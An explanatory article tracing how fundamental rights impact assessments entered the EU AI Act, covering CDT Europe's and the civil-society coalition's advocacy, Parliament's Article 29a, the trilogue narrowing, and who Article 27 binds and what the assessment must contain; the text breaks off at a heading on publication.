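# CDT Europe and Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU AI Act

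## What is a fundamental rights impact assessment, and why did CDT Europe want deployers to make one?

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a written assessment of how an organisation's planned use of an AI system may affect people's fundamental rights. The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, requires some organisations to make one before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from 2021, did not include this duty. Civil-society groups campaigned for it, Parliament put it into its June 2023 negotiating position as Article 29a, and a narrower version became Article 27 of the law.

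The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe) is a digital-rights organisation in Brussels and the European arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) in Washington. It supported the FRIA duty alongside a much larger coalition of European groups, whose demands were more detailed.

### Risk tiers, providers and deployers

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, sets strict conditions for high-risk systems, requires little more than transparency from others, and leaves most AI alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because it is used in one of the areas listed in Annex III. CDT Europe's explainer, *A Series on the EU AI Act* (Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan, 2024), lists the eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits,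 law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is not classed as high-risk if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, called the "user" in early drafts of the Act, is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a tool for screening CVs and a hospital uses it to choose nurses, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

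The rights at stake are those in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including dignity, privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and an effective remedy. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) count 23 rights that the AI Act names and trace them to the Charter. Most of these rights are not absolute, and the law allows interference with them if it serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. An assessor therefore has to weigh the interference against the deployer's purpose in using the system.

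### The case for a duty on deployers

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 put most duties on providers. They had to manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation and design for human oversight. They also had to put each system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements that providers carried out themselves for most Annex III systems. Users had much less to do under Article 29, which required them to follow the provider's instructions, keep their input data relevant and monitor the system. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups, objected that users had no obligation to analyse a system's effect on fundamental rights, consult the people affected or reduce the harm.

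The argument for such an obligation is that the risk has to be assessed again at the point of use, by the deployer, who knows the setting. Before sale, a provider can test a system's accuracy and document its limits, but it often cannot know who will buy the system, which people the buyer will apply it to, what will depend on the output, or whether anyone will be able to contest a mistake. Part of the risk comes from these facts, and would remain even if the design were faultless. EDRi gives the example of a facial authentication system that meets every technical requirement but still puts visitors to a particular shopping centre under disproportionate surveillance.

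*Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023), a legal opinion from the data-rights firm AWO, describes a system that predicts how good a person is at solving problems. When an online game uses it to set a new player's starting level, a wrong prediction makes the game dull at first. If a public administration used the same system to sort job applicants, the same error could deny someone a job.

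The Act's own tiers already separate these two uses, because Annex III covers recruitment but not online games. The comparison therefore doesn't fully make the case for an FRIA, which depends on risk varying within a high-risk area. Suppose two employers buy the sorting tool. One uses the score to guide discussion at interviews, while the other automatically rejects the lower-scoring half of several thousand applicants, many of whom took the test in their second language. The provider and its conformity assessment are the same, but the danger of discrimination is far greater in the second case.

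One difficulty with this argument is that a deployer knows the setting but may understand very little about the system. A town council, for example, cannot find out on its own how a vendor's model errs. The coalition proposed that deployers use the information that Article 13 of the proposal already required providers to give them. An FRIA would then be only as good as the provider's documentation. But leaving the assessment to providers would not solve the problem, because even a provider with perfect knowledge of its model would not know about the second-language applicants.

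EDRi also argued, on political grounds, that if the law relies on providers to find and fix every problem, large technology firms end up deciding how public services run, whether or not they have the expertise or interest to protect people's rights.

### What CDT Europe asked for

CDT Europe's parent organisation, CDT, supported the idea before the Act existed and before CDT Europe published papers on it. In June 2020 the Commission was consulting on a white paper about AI, and *Center for Democracy & Technology's Response to the European Commission Consultation* (2020) called for regular human rights impact assessments of potentially impactful systems, with review by independent experts. CDT argued that no public authority should use a system if an assessment found significant risks that nobody could mitigate, and that assessments by or for states should be open to the public.

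In May 2021, weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act, CDT Europe answered a consultation by CAHAI, the Council of Europe's committee on artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and CAHAI was working on elements of its own legal framework. The reply was therefore not a comment on the AI Act, but it shows how CDT Europe reasoned at the time. CDT Europe wrote that self-regulation had failed and that the remedy was a combination of risk assessments, human rights impact assessments and duties to explain how AI systems reach their results.

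In its reply, CDT Europe treated a system's risk as dependent on how it is used. A music-streaming app that recommends songs might count as low-risk, but it would become high-risk if it began to analyse speech to detect a listener's emotional state or gender. CDT Europe also wanted assessors to ask whether people could avoid the system, since someone who needs a job has little choice about how an employer recruits.

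However, the impact assessment CDT Europe asked for differed from what became the FRIA. It proposed a risk analysis beforehand and a human rights impact assessment afterwards to establish "the actual impact", with the results used in later risk assessments. It also wanted independent third parties to audit systems for discrimination, under rules set by the state and with a legally required consultation process. CDT Europe did not say in this reply that deployers should write the impact assessments. Its closest point to the later argument was about liability, where it held that the people who selected or deployed a system should be responsible when the system acts on its own decisions.

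CDT Europe also made a submission on the Commission's AI Act. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan recall one of its criticisms, that the Act's risk categories shifted between context, technology and human rights.

CDT Europe explicitly endorsed FRIAs in July 2023, after Parliament had adopted its position. In *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, Ceraulo and Reis (2023) wrote that CDT Europe had consistently warned of the limits of a risk-based approach and argued for a rights-based one. They considered FRIAs an important element of the Act because they would increase accountability "in private and public sectors alike" by giving organisations a process for identifying, assessing and mitigating effects on rights. This endorsement made no exception for private companies, which matters for what came later. However, Ceraulo and Reis were commenting on a text that Parliament had already written, and they credited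 it to "extensive pressure from civil society" without claiming a particular share of the credit for CDT Europe.

### What the coalition asked for

Much of that pressure came from a coalition around European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital-rights groups. As early as August 2021, EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) called for users to conduct and publish a human rights impact assessment before use, and coalition member Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) listed the relative lack of obligations on users among its six main issues.

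The coalition's joint statement followed on 30 November 2021. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* sets out the demand that every user of a high-risk system be required to conduct and publish an FRIA covering the environment and the broader public interest as well as people's rights. CDT Europe is not among the ten drafters or the 115 organisations on AlgorithmWatch's list. The number of signatories later reached 123.

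In February 2022 nine of the groups turned the demand into draft law, and CDT Europe was not one of the nine. The full draft, which EDRi circulated under the same title as its paper on users, would have added an article with these terms:

- Before each new deployment, the user describes the system's purpose, where and for how long it will run, whether it is lawful, and its likely effects on rights, on marginalised people and on the environment.
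- The user sets out how it will mitigate the harms and how well it expects the measures to work. If it cannot find adequate measures, it may not use the system.
- Equality bodies, consumer and data protection agencies, and other stakeholders get six weeks to comment.
- If the user goes ahead, it publishes the results in the Act's public database.

Parliament's first draft report, published in April 2022, did not propose fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022), the coalition's response, welcomed other new duties on users but argued that without FRIAs the Act would offer no meaningful way to hold users to account. By June 2023, Parliament supported the idea.

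The coalition then tried to protect and extend what it had won. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2023), 150 organisations appealed to the EU institutions on 12 July 2023, at the start of the trilogues, the closed negotiations on the final text. Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*, the statement it drafted with twelve other groups, called for "all public and private" deployers to be obliged to conduct and publish an FRIA before each deployment, and to meaningfully involve civil society and affected people. CDT Europe is not on this list either.

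The two campaigns ran in parallel and had contacts. In July 2021, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2021) thanked Iverna McGowan, later named as CDT Europe's director, for feedback on its position paper on the Act. ECNL went on to help draft the 2022 amendments. This is evidence of cooperation, but it does not show that CDT Europe itself demanded the six-week consultation or the rule against use without mitigation.

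### Did other assessments already cover the ground?

Opponents of the duty replied that the law already required this work. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to make a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's "rights and freedoms" at high risk. Article 9 of the AI Act proposal required providers to run a risk-management system, and Articles 61 to 63 provided for monitoring and incident reports once a system was in use. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* (2023) presented the FRIA as an addition to existing impact assessments and asked whether it was one of deployers' heaviest responsibilities.

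The AWO opinion of August 2023 was the coalition side's most thorough answer. It was also part of the campaign. The advocacy network Avaaz, which had signed the July statement, hosted the opinion on its website and used it in a September brief against "myths" about FRIAs (Avaaz, 2023). Lawrence-Archer relied only on the client's instructions for the opponents' arguments and named no opponent.

The reply is convincing on the AI Act's own provisions. Article 9 binds providers, who cannot foresee every setting, and requiring them to try would burden them with an endless list of hypothetical uses. Monitoring and incident reports apply after something has gone wrong, when, as Lawrence-Archer notes, people struggle to get redress. The opinion concedes that Article 9 helps somewhat to protect rights, and more so in Parliament's version, which expressly named fundamental rights.

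The dispute over DPIAs is more evenly balanced. The opinion's clearest legal point is that the GDPR requires a DPIA only where somebody processes personal data, and an AI system can endanger rights without processing any. Lawrence-Archer offers four examples. A navigation app that sends traffic down residential streets and a railway that sets fares by predicted demand may both do harm, but neither fits easily into Annex III. The nearest area is critical infrastructure, which Parliament's Article 29a exempted. Police patrols allocated from anonymised crime statistics are also a doubtful case, since the Annex III entries on policing centre on individuals. The fourth example is stronger. A border agency predicts where unseaworthy migrant boats will appear, using only data on the routes of earlier boats, and sends no patrol where it expects none. If the system fails to predict a boat, people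 could drown, yet no DPIA would have been required. Parliament's high-risk list seems to cover such a system, since Ceraulo and Reis report that Parliament had added systems for forecasting migratory movements and border crossings. The gap therefore exists but is probably narrow, and the opinion itself accepts that deploying AI will often involve personal data.

The opinion also points out that "high-risk" means different things in the two laws. A tool that schedules job interviews would be high-risk AI under the Commission's text, but its use of personal data would probably not require a DPIA. This example shows that the two duties differ, but it hardly supports adding an FRIA. If scheduling interviews threatens nobody's rights, an FRIA for it is the kind of paperwork that opponents complained about.

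A compulsory DPIA must consider risks to "rights and freedoms", a phrase wide enough to include discrimination or free speech, as EU data protection authorities said in joint guidance in 2017. Lawrence-Archer argues that practice is narrower. French guidance illustrates risk with a bribed employee and illegitimate access to files, while the Irish regulator's examples include improper disclosure and data kept too long, but not algorithmic bias. These examples are suggestive, but they come from only a handful of countries. Lawrence-Archer admits in the opinion that, because organisations rarely publish their DPIAs, it cannot show conclusively that they neglect other rights. Even if they do, better guidance on DPIAs might fix the problem with less effort than a new assessment.

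Research by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) gives the opinion some support. CDT Europe's 2021 reply to CAHAI cited the agency's December 2020 report, based on 100 interviews, which found that many organisations did not understand how to take a rights-based approach to data despite the GDPR. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that many providers and deployers still did not know how to assess risks to rights. They had evidently not learned this from the GDPR's general wording. But the finding is also awkward for advocates of FRIAs, because requiring organisations to assess these risks does not teach them how.

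Parliament's text clearly imposed stronger obligations than the GDPR. Under the GDPR, an organisation need not publish its DPIA, and it must consult the regulator only if the risk would be high without mitigating measures. If the risks are unmanageable, the regulator is responsible for stepping in. Article 29a barred deployers from using a system if they could not plan to mitigate its risks, and it required public bodies and the largest platforms to publish a summary of their assessment. These were the opinion's best arguments against the charge of duplication, though Lawrence-Archer acknowledged in a footnote that they depended on how the article was finally drafted. The opinion overstates the contrast on consulting affected people. The GDPR requires this only "where appropriate", but Article 29a required deployers to involve those people's representatives only "to best extent possible".

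Where the two assessments still overlapped, both the coalition's draft and Parliament's had the deployer carry them out together. According to the opinion, the assessments have a "relatively similar" structure, with a description of the use, an assessment of the risks and a plan to address them. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) builds on that similarity, proposing software that would carry information from one assessment into the other. The final Act allows this reuse.

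## What did Parliament adopt in 2023, and what did the trilogue remove?

In June 2023 Parliament adopted a duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It covered almost every deployer of an Annex III system, public or private, and barred deployers from using a system if they could not plan for the risks. The trilogue removed that bar and the provision on consulting affected groups, and it exempted most private companies from the duty. The Council's starting position had included no such duty, so the governments also made a concession.

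### How the idea entered Parliament's position

Two parliamentary committees shared responsibility for the AI Act, with Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache of Romania as co-rapporteurs. Their first draft report left out the FRIA. Ceraulo and Reis suggest a possible reason in CDT Europe's June 2023 bulletin, recalling that the co-rapporteurs at first agreed only on the least controversial parts of the law, to build momentum.

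By 30 June 2022, when the committees debated some 3,000 amendments, Benifei had called the FRIA "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. The Socialists and Democrats group wanted an assessment before any use of a high-risk system, and several other groups agreed.

On 11 January 2023 the co-rapporteurs discussed compromise wording. Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of a fundamental rights impact* lists four elements: geographical scope, risks to particular groups, environmental impact and conformity with existing law. All four reappear in the text the plenary adopted on 14 June 2023.

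### What Article 29a required

The article is Amendment 413 in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023). It covered systems that were high-risk because of their use in an Annex III area, except critical infrastructure. It did not cover systems that were high-risk only as safety components of products. It applied to deployers of any size or legal form, so a ministry, a bank and a ten-person recruitment agency using a covered system would all have had to carry out an assessment.

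The deployer had to outline the system's purpose, where and for how long it would run, and which categories of people it was likely to affect. It had to verify that the use complied with EU and national law on fundamental rights. It had to set out the foreseeable impact on those rights, the specific risks of harm to marginalised or vulnerable people, and any foreseeable damage to the environment. It also had to provide a detailed plan for mitigating the harms and describe a governance system with human oversight, complaint-handling and redress.

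If the deployer could not come up with a detailed plan to mitigate the risks, it had to refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the national supervisory authority without undue delay. The authority had to take this information into account when investigating risky systems. The duty not to use the system was the strongest rule in the article, but deployers judged their own plans. Nobody had to approve a plan beforehand, and the article set no limit on the remaining risk, so a careless deployer could have used the system with a detailed but useless plan.

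The duty applied to the first use. A deployer could draw on an earlier FRIA or the provider's assessment in similar cases, but had to carry out a new one if it considered the original no longer valid.

During the assessment, the deployer also had to notify the supervisory authority and relevant stakeholders. It had to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, as far as possible, and give bodies such as equality agencies, consumer agencies and trade unions six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) could skip this step, but they still had to write the assessment and could not use a system without a plan. Public authorities could also obtain an exemption when the Act allowed them to use a system before its conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

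Only public authorities and "gatekeepers", the largest platforms under the EU's Digital Markets Act, had to publish a summary of their FRIA in the AI Act's database. The article also required deployers to publish any accompanying DPIA "as an addendum", but did not specify how this applied to companies with no duty to publish their FRIA, such as ordinary employers or insurers. Kluwer Competition Law Blog called these links between the two laws "not so clear" and expected negotiators to refine them.

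### Where the duty stood among CDT Europe's priorities

In the June bulletin, Ceraulo and Reis listed the FRIA fourth among six features of Parliament's text. They described a duty to identify the people affected, assess the impact on Charter rights, especially for marginalised communities, and draft a mitigation plan. They did not mention the six-week consultation, publication, or the ban on using a system without a mitigation plan.

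The bulletin's section on what negotiators still had to address did not mention FRIAs. Ceraulo and Reis mainly wanted the Council to ban untargeted facial recognition by police and migration authorities. They also asked for police and migration systems to appear in the public database, and for a way to complain to a national authority, backed by penalties. These priorities are understandable, because the Council had just widened the exceptions for police. The following month's bulletin had a separate section on FRIAs, which did cover the consultation period.

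### The Council's conditions

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had agreed a position on 6 December 2022 that did not include an FRIA. It relied on the GDPR's existing rules instead, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*. Spain took over the Council presidency on 1 July 2023 and became responsible for negotiating on the governments' behalf. It asked for their views on 5 July, and one option was to move towards Parliament's position but drop the six-week consultation.

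Five days later the presidency put its conditions in writing. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note preparing the July trilogue, it suggested accepting an FRIA with these changes:

- Only public-sector users would have to make one.
- It would cover only matters that other legal duties, such as the DPIA, did not.
- Users would check that the provider had met its own duties on risk management, data and information, and would then assess only the risks that remained.
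- Consultation would be voluntary or disappear.

The trilogue of 18 July settled most of the chapter on innovation but left the FRIA open. The presidency then circulated a paper on fundamental rights, which Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) dates to 13 October. Kluwer Competition Law Blog describes the paper's three options, all of which would apply only to public authorities. The first would keep Parliament's structure but limit the assessment to matters that the rest of the Act did not cover. The second would have deployers send information to the authority on a template, such as an online form. The third would remove the separate article and merge the assessment into the Act's other requirements.

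Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reported that the next trilogue, on 24 October, did not resolve the matter either. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) lists the FRIA, the bans on certain AI practices, the exceptions for police and the rules on sustainability as parts of a "package deal" that negotiators planned for 6 December. Either side could then trade concessions on the FRIA for concessions on facial recognition.

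### Burden, duplication and the replies

One of two arguments for the narrowing was that FRIAs would be too burdensome. Two DLA Piper lawyers wrote on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog that many critics, and the Council, feared the extra work could deter companies from using AI in Europe. They added that many organisations might lack the skill to understand a high-risk system's risks and assess them for each fundamental right.

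Avaaz answered with a September 2023 poll of 800 people working in Spanish SMEs. About 85% agreed that the law should require all companies to assess fundamental rights before deploying high-risk AI. The poll is weak evidence because Avaaz was campaigning for the duty and the respondents would not necessarily have to pay for the assessments or write them. Avaaz also cited a group of investors with €1.55 trillion in assets, who had told the Commission that human rights impact assessments reduce exposure to liability. That benefit is as much a reason for companies to do the assessments voluntarily as it is for the law to require them.

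The burden argument does not justify the line the Council drew. If the worry is that small organisations lack lawyers and engineers, the law should give those organisations relief, and Parliament had already given them some. The Council's line would have exempted a multinational employer while binding a village council. During the trilogues, the coalition also argued in Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* that a risk to rights is no less severe when a private company causes it, for instance at work.

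The presidency's other argument was that the assessments would duplicate duties under the GDPR and the planned Due Diligence Directive, which would give private companies "similar obligations". The directive was not yet law, and the argument could apply only to companies it would cover. A general duty to look for human rights problems in a business also would not necessarily make an employer examine a particular hiring system before using it. The presidency had a stronger case against repeated work. A deployer gains little from redoing a provider's accuracy tests, and Parliament itself allowed deployers to reuse existing assessments.

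Academics and campaigners also defended Parliament's version. In September, more than 100 academics signed the Brussels Privacy Hub's *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment* (2023). They asked for clear criteria, public summaries, participation by the people affected, and a role for independent public authorities.

CDT Europe joined the defence at the end of that month as one of more than sixty signatories of *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law* (2023), an open letter on Amnesty International's website. The signatories wanted FRIAs for all high-risk systems "in line with" Article 29a, and wanted the findings made public. They compared the duty to the risk assessments that very large platforms already had to carry out under the Digital Services Act. They also warned about the exemption that let providers judge an Annex III system not to be high-risk, because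 a provider that used it would also release every deployer of that system from the FRIA.

Twelve organisations wrote to the MEPs Benifei and Tudorache on 23 October, the day before the trilogue, urging them to resist attempts to dilute FRIAs (Amnesty International, *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections*, 2023). CDT Europe did not sign the letter. On 15 November, Benifei said publicly that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*.

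### The December deal

By late November the presidency had accepted that it could not avoid the duty. In its note of 24 November, again titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023), it told governments that "some form" of FRIA was "absolutely necessary" for an overall agreement with Parliament. It proposed a "light version", easy to comply with, in which a simple notification to the market surveillance authority would replace the consultation. The scope had grown since July to include, besides public bodies, private companies providing "services of general interest", which the draft defined as services that carry specific public service obligations.

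The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after more than 36 hours of talks. JD Supra's *EU AI Act Agreed* reported that the duty to assess fundamental rights impacts would bind public bodies and some financial services companies. ECNL, a member of the coalition, welcomed the duty in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) but feared "human rights washing" if the final text lacked clear criteria, transparency and a role for outsiders.

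Technical meetings then finished the wording, and the governments' ambassadors endorsed it on 2 February 2024. The February version of *Article 29a* is in some respects stronger than the presidency's November draft, which covered only risks to vulnerable people. It covers risks to every group likely to be affected, and it adds internal governance and complaint mechanisms. The presidency had wanted since July to have deployers assess only the risks that providers had left over, but the February text does not limit them in this way. It also extends to all deployers of systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance.

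### Who influenced the result?

The wording of Article 29a is the best evidence of outside influence on Parliament. The article followed the coalition's February 2022 draft in most of its elements, including the six-week consultation. Because six weeks is an arbitrary period, its appearance in both texts is hard to explain unless Parliament's drafters worked from the coalition's proposal or from amendments based on it.

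MEPs narrowed that proposal by exempting critical infrastructure, relieving small firms of the consultation requirement and sparing most private deployers from the publication requirement. They also supplied the bargaining power. When the presidency gave way in November, it cited the need for a deal with Parliament and did not mention campaigners' arguments. ECNL credited the duty's survival to two years of advocacy by itself and the EDRi coalition, which is plausible for Parliament's position but harder to show for the Council's change of mind.

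There is much less public evidence of CDT Europe's role. Article 29a does not include its distinctive requests of 2021, which were independent third-party audits and an impact assessment after deployment. Its explicit endorsement came after the vote, and three other groups wrote the September letter: the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, the European Civic Forum and ECNL. On the published evidence, CDT Europe endorsed a demand that others had written and Parliament had already adopted, though it may have argued for FRIAs in private meetings with MEPs or officials.

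### The two texts compared

The February text became Article 27 of the Act. The most important loss is Parliament's rule that a deployer with no plan for reducing the harm had to stop. Under the final version, a deployer must say what it will do if the harm occurs, but can still go ahead. The loss of consultation makes this worse, because the deployer need not tell the people best placed to dispute its answer about the assessment before use begins. Negotiators weakened a neighbouring rule in the same way. Parliament wanted employers to consult workers' representatives before using high-risk AI, but the compromise only required employers to inform them.

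The Act kept part of the publication requirement in its registration rules, outside the FRIA article. Most public authorities must enter a summary of their FRIA in the EU database, although police and migration authorities do not have to make theirs public.

| Element | Parliament, June 2023 | Text endorsed in February 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All deployers of Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of credit-scoring and life and health insurance systems; same exception | Weakened |
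| Purpose of use | Outline of the intended purpose | Description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system | Kept |
| Place and time | Geographic and temporal scope | Period and frequency of use only | Weakened |
| People affected | Categories of people and groups | The same | Kept |
| Legality | Check against EU and national fundamental rights law | No such check | Dropped |
| Impact on rights | A separate element of the assessment | The general aim of the assessment; the list of elements refers only to "risks of harm" | Weakened |
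| Marginalised groups | Specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable people | Specific risks to all affected groups, with no special mention of these | Weakened in focus |
| Environment | Foreseeable adverse impact | Nothing | Dropped |
| Mitigation | Detailed plan to reduce the harms | Measures to take if the risks materialise | Weakened |
| Governance | Human oversight, complaints and redress | Human oversight, internal governance and complaints | Weakened |
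| No adequate plan | Deployer must not use the system | Nothing | Dropped |
| Reuse of earlier assessments | Allowed in similar cases | Allowed in similar cases | Kept |
| Change during use | New assessment | Update of the information | Weakened |
| Notice to the authority | During the assessment; SMEs exempt | Afterwards, with the results on a completed template | Kept in another form |
| Affected groups | Involvement where possible, with six weeks for bodies to respond; SMEs exempt | Nothing | Dropped |
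| Publication | Summary from public authorities and gatekeepers | Nothing in the article; separate registration rules for public authorities | Weakened |
| Link to the DPIA | Joint assessment, with the DPIA published as an addendum | Joint assessment, no addendum | Weakened |
| Template | None | Questionnaire from the AI Office | Added |

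## Whom does Article 27 bind, and what must they do?

Article 27 binds public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. They must write an FRIA before they first use a high-risk system, then send the results to the market surveillance authority. Most private employers do not have to write one. The fine that law firms often quote for breaches of the high-risk rules, €15 million or 3% of turnover, applies to Article 27 only in rare cases.

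### The scope test

A deployer can find out whether it owes an FRIA by working through the conditions of *Article 27* in order:

1. The system must be high-risk because of its use in an Annex III area. A system that is high-risk only as a safety component of a product needs no FRIA.
2. The area of use must not be critical infrastructure, which is point 2 of Annex III.
3. The deployer must be a body governed by public law or a private entity providing public services. Any other deployer owes an FRIA only if the system evaluates people's creditworthiness (point 5(b)) or assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance (point 5(c)).

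Even a ministry does not have to carry out a FRIA for a system it uses if the provider has applied the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, unless an authority overturns the provider's decision. The provider must document that decision, and national authorities can ask to see the reasons. FRA warned in its 2025 report that the Act's broad definitions of AI systems and high-risk AI could create loopholes.

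The Act does not define "public service". Recital 96, in the Act's non-binding preamble, links private providers of public services to tasks in the public interest and gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. The list is open-ended, so a private bus company might also provide a public service, but the recital does not make this clear.

### One CV-screening tool in three organisations

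Suppose a provider sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Annex III covers recruitment, and ranking people by their work history is a form of profiling, so the provider could hardly claim the system is exempt.

A ministry that uses the tool to choose clerks must carry out an FRIA because it is a public body, but a private clothing retailer that uses it to choose shop assistants does not have to, even if it has far more applicants. CDT Europe's 2023 endorsement included private companies of this kind, but the final text left them out.

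A private hospital that uses the tool to choose nurses probably has to carry out an FRIA. Healthcare is one of the recital's examples, and Article 27 bases the duty on the kind of organisation, even if the system plays no part in the public service. The ministry has to assess its recruitment tool on the same basis, so this literal reading seems the better one. A hospital could still argue that hiring nurses is not itself a public service, that the duty exists to protect people who depend on the service, and that its job applicants need no more protection than the retailer's.

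It is less clear whether a clinic that treats only paying customers, such as one for cosmetic surgery, provides a public service. The Council presidency's draft of November 2023 covered only services with specific public service obligations, but the final text does not include that condition.

Any deployer, whatever kind of organisation it is, must carry out an FRIA for a system that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals. A bank therefore needs one for its credit-scoring tool, and the clothing retailer would need one if it used AI to score customers who applied for store credit. The bank would not need one to rank its own job applicants or to score companies. Recital 96 mentions "banking or insurance entities" only as examples of organisations that use the listed systems.

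### What the retailer still has to do

The retailer still has the duties that bind every deployer of a high-risk system. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk, in *Article 26*, sets them out. For the CV tool, the main ones are these:

- The retailer follows the provider's instructions and assigns oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it.
- It makes sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
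- It monitors the tool and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months.
- It tells applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it uses AI on existing staff, it informs them and their representatives beforehand.
- It reports serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it informs them and suspends use.

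The retailer will usually need a DPIA too, because the tool evaluates people automatically and the ranking affects who gets a job. The retailer must use the provider's information to write it. The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so the retailer would need a specific legal ground to let the tool reject people without human involvement. The main duties the retailer avoids are identifying the risks to each affected group and sending the results to an authority.

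### Systems already on the market

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. If a high-risk system was on the market before that date, the Act generally applies to it only after its design changes significantly, under the transitional rule in the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

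A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring model for years without writing an FRIA. It could apparently even buy the model in 2029, because the transitional rule also covers later copies of the same model. This fits badly with the main argument for FRIAs, which is that risk depends on the setting. If the bank began to apply the model to a new group of borrowers, the danger to their rights might grow considerably, but the Act would still not require an assessment because the model's design had not changed.

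### What the assessment contains

Article 27(1) lists six elements. For the ministry's CV tool, they might look like this:

| Element | What the deployer must describe | What the ministry might write |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | How it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The tool ranks applications for clerical posts, and a personnel officer reads the top fifty |
| (b) Time | Period and frequency of use | Two recruitment rounds a year for three years |
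| (c) People | Categories of people and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, including disabled people, parents returning to work and people with foreign qualifications |
| (d) Risks | Specific risks of harm to these people, taking the provider's information into account | Low rankings for CVs with career gaps, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage |
| (e) Oversight | How it will carry out human oversight under the instructions for use | A trained officer can overrule any ranking |
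| (f) Response | Measures if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | The ministry stops using the rankings and rereads rejected applications, and a named official handles complaints |

Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, describes this list as exhaustive. If that is right, the ministry could complete every row without considering whether it needs the tool or whether the likely harm is proportionate to the time saved. None of the six elements expressly requires a proportionality test, but a court might find one in Article 27's opening requirement to assess the impact on fundamental rights.

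The GDPR is stricter on this point. A DPIA must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and set out measures to address the risks, whereas element (f) concerns what happens after a risk materialises. A CV tool always processes personal data, so the ministry's DPIA will probably cover some of what its FRIA can leave out.

### Reuse, updates and notification

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. The article does not define "similar" or specify whether the earlier FRIA must be the deployer's own. If one ministry has assessed a tool for hiring clerks, a second ministry using it for the same purpose could reasonably start from that assessment. Relying on the provider's assessment is harder to justify, since the provider does not know the deployer's setting.

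The deployer judges whether any of the six elements has changed and, if so, must update the information. The article does not expressly require it to send the new version to the authority, so a ministry that extended the tool from clerks to tax inspectors might update its own file while the authority kept the old one.

After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results on a template from the AI Office. The European Commission asked for comments on a draft in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The deployer can start using the system without the authority's approval. Deployers may be exempt from notification, though not from the FRIA itself, when an authority has exceptionally allowed them to use a system before its conformity assessment.

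The Digital Omnibus changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. Under the original wording, the FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the obligations, which left it unclear how much the deployer had to write again. Article 27 now lets the deployer cross-refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This should save work, but a DPIA cannot replace the FRIA, because the deployer must still cover anything the DPIA leaves out. Organisations do not normally file their DPIAs with a regulator, so an authority that receives an FRIA full of cross-references may have to ask for the DPIA to understand it.

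### What becomes public

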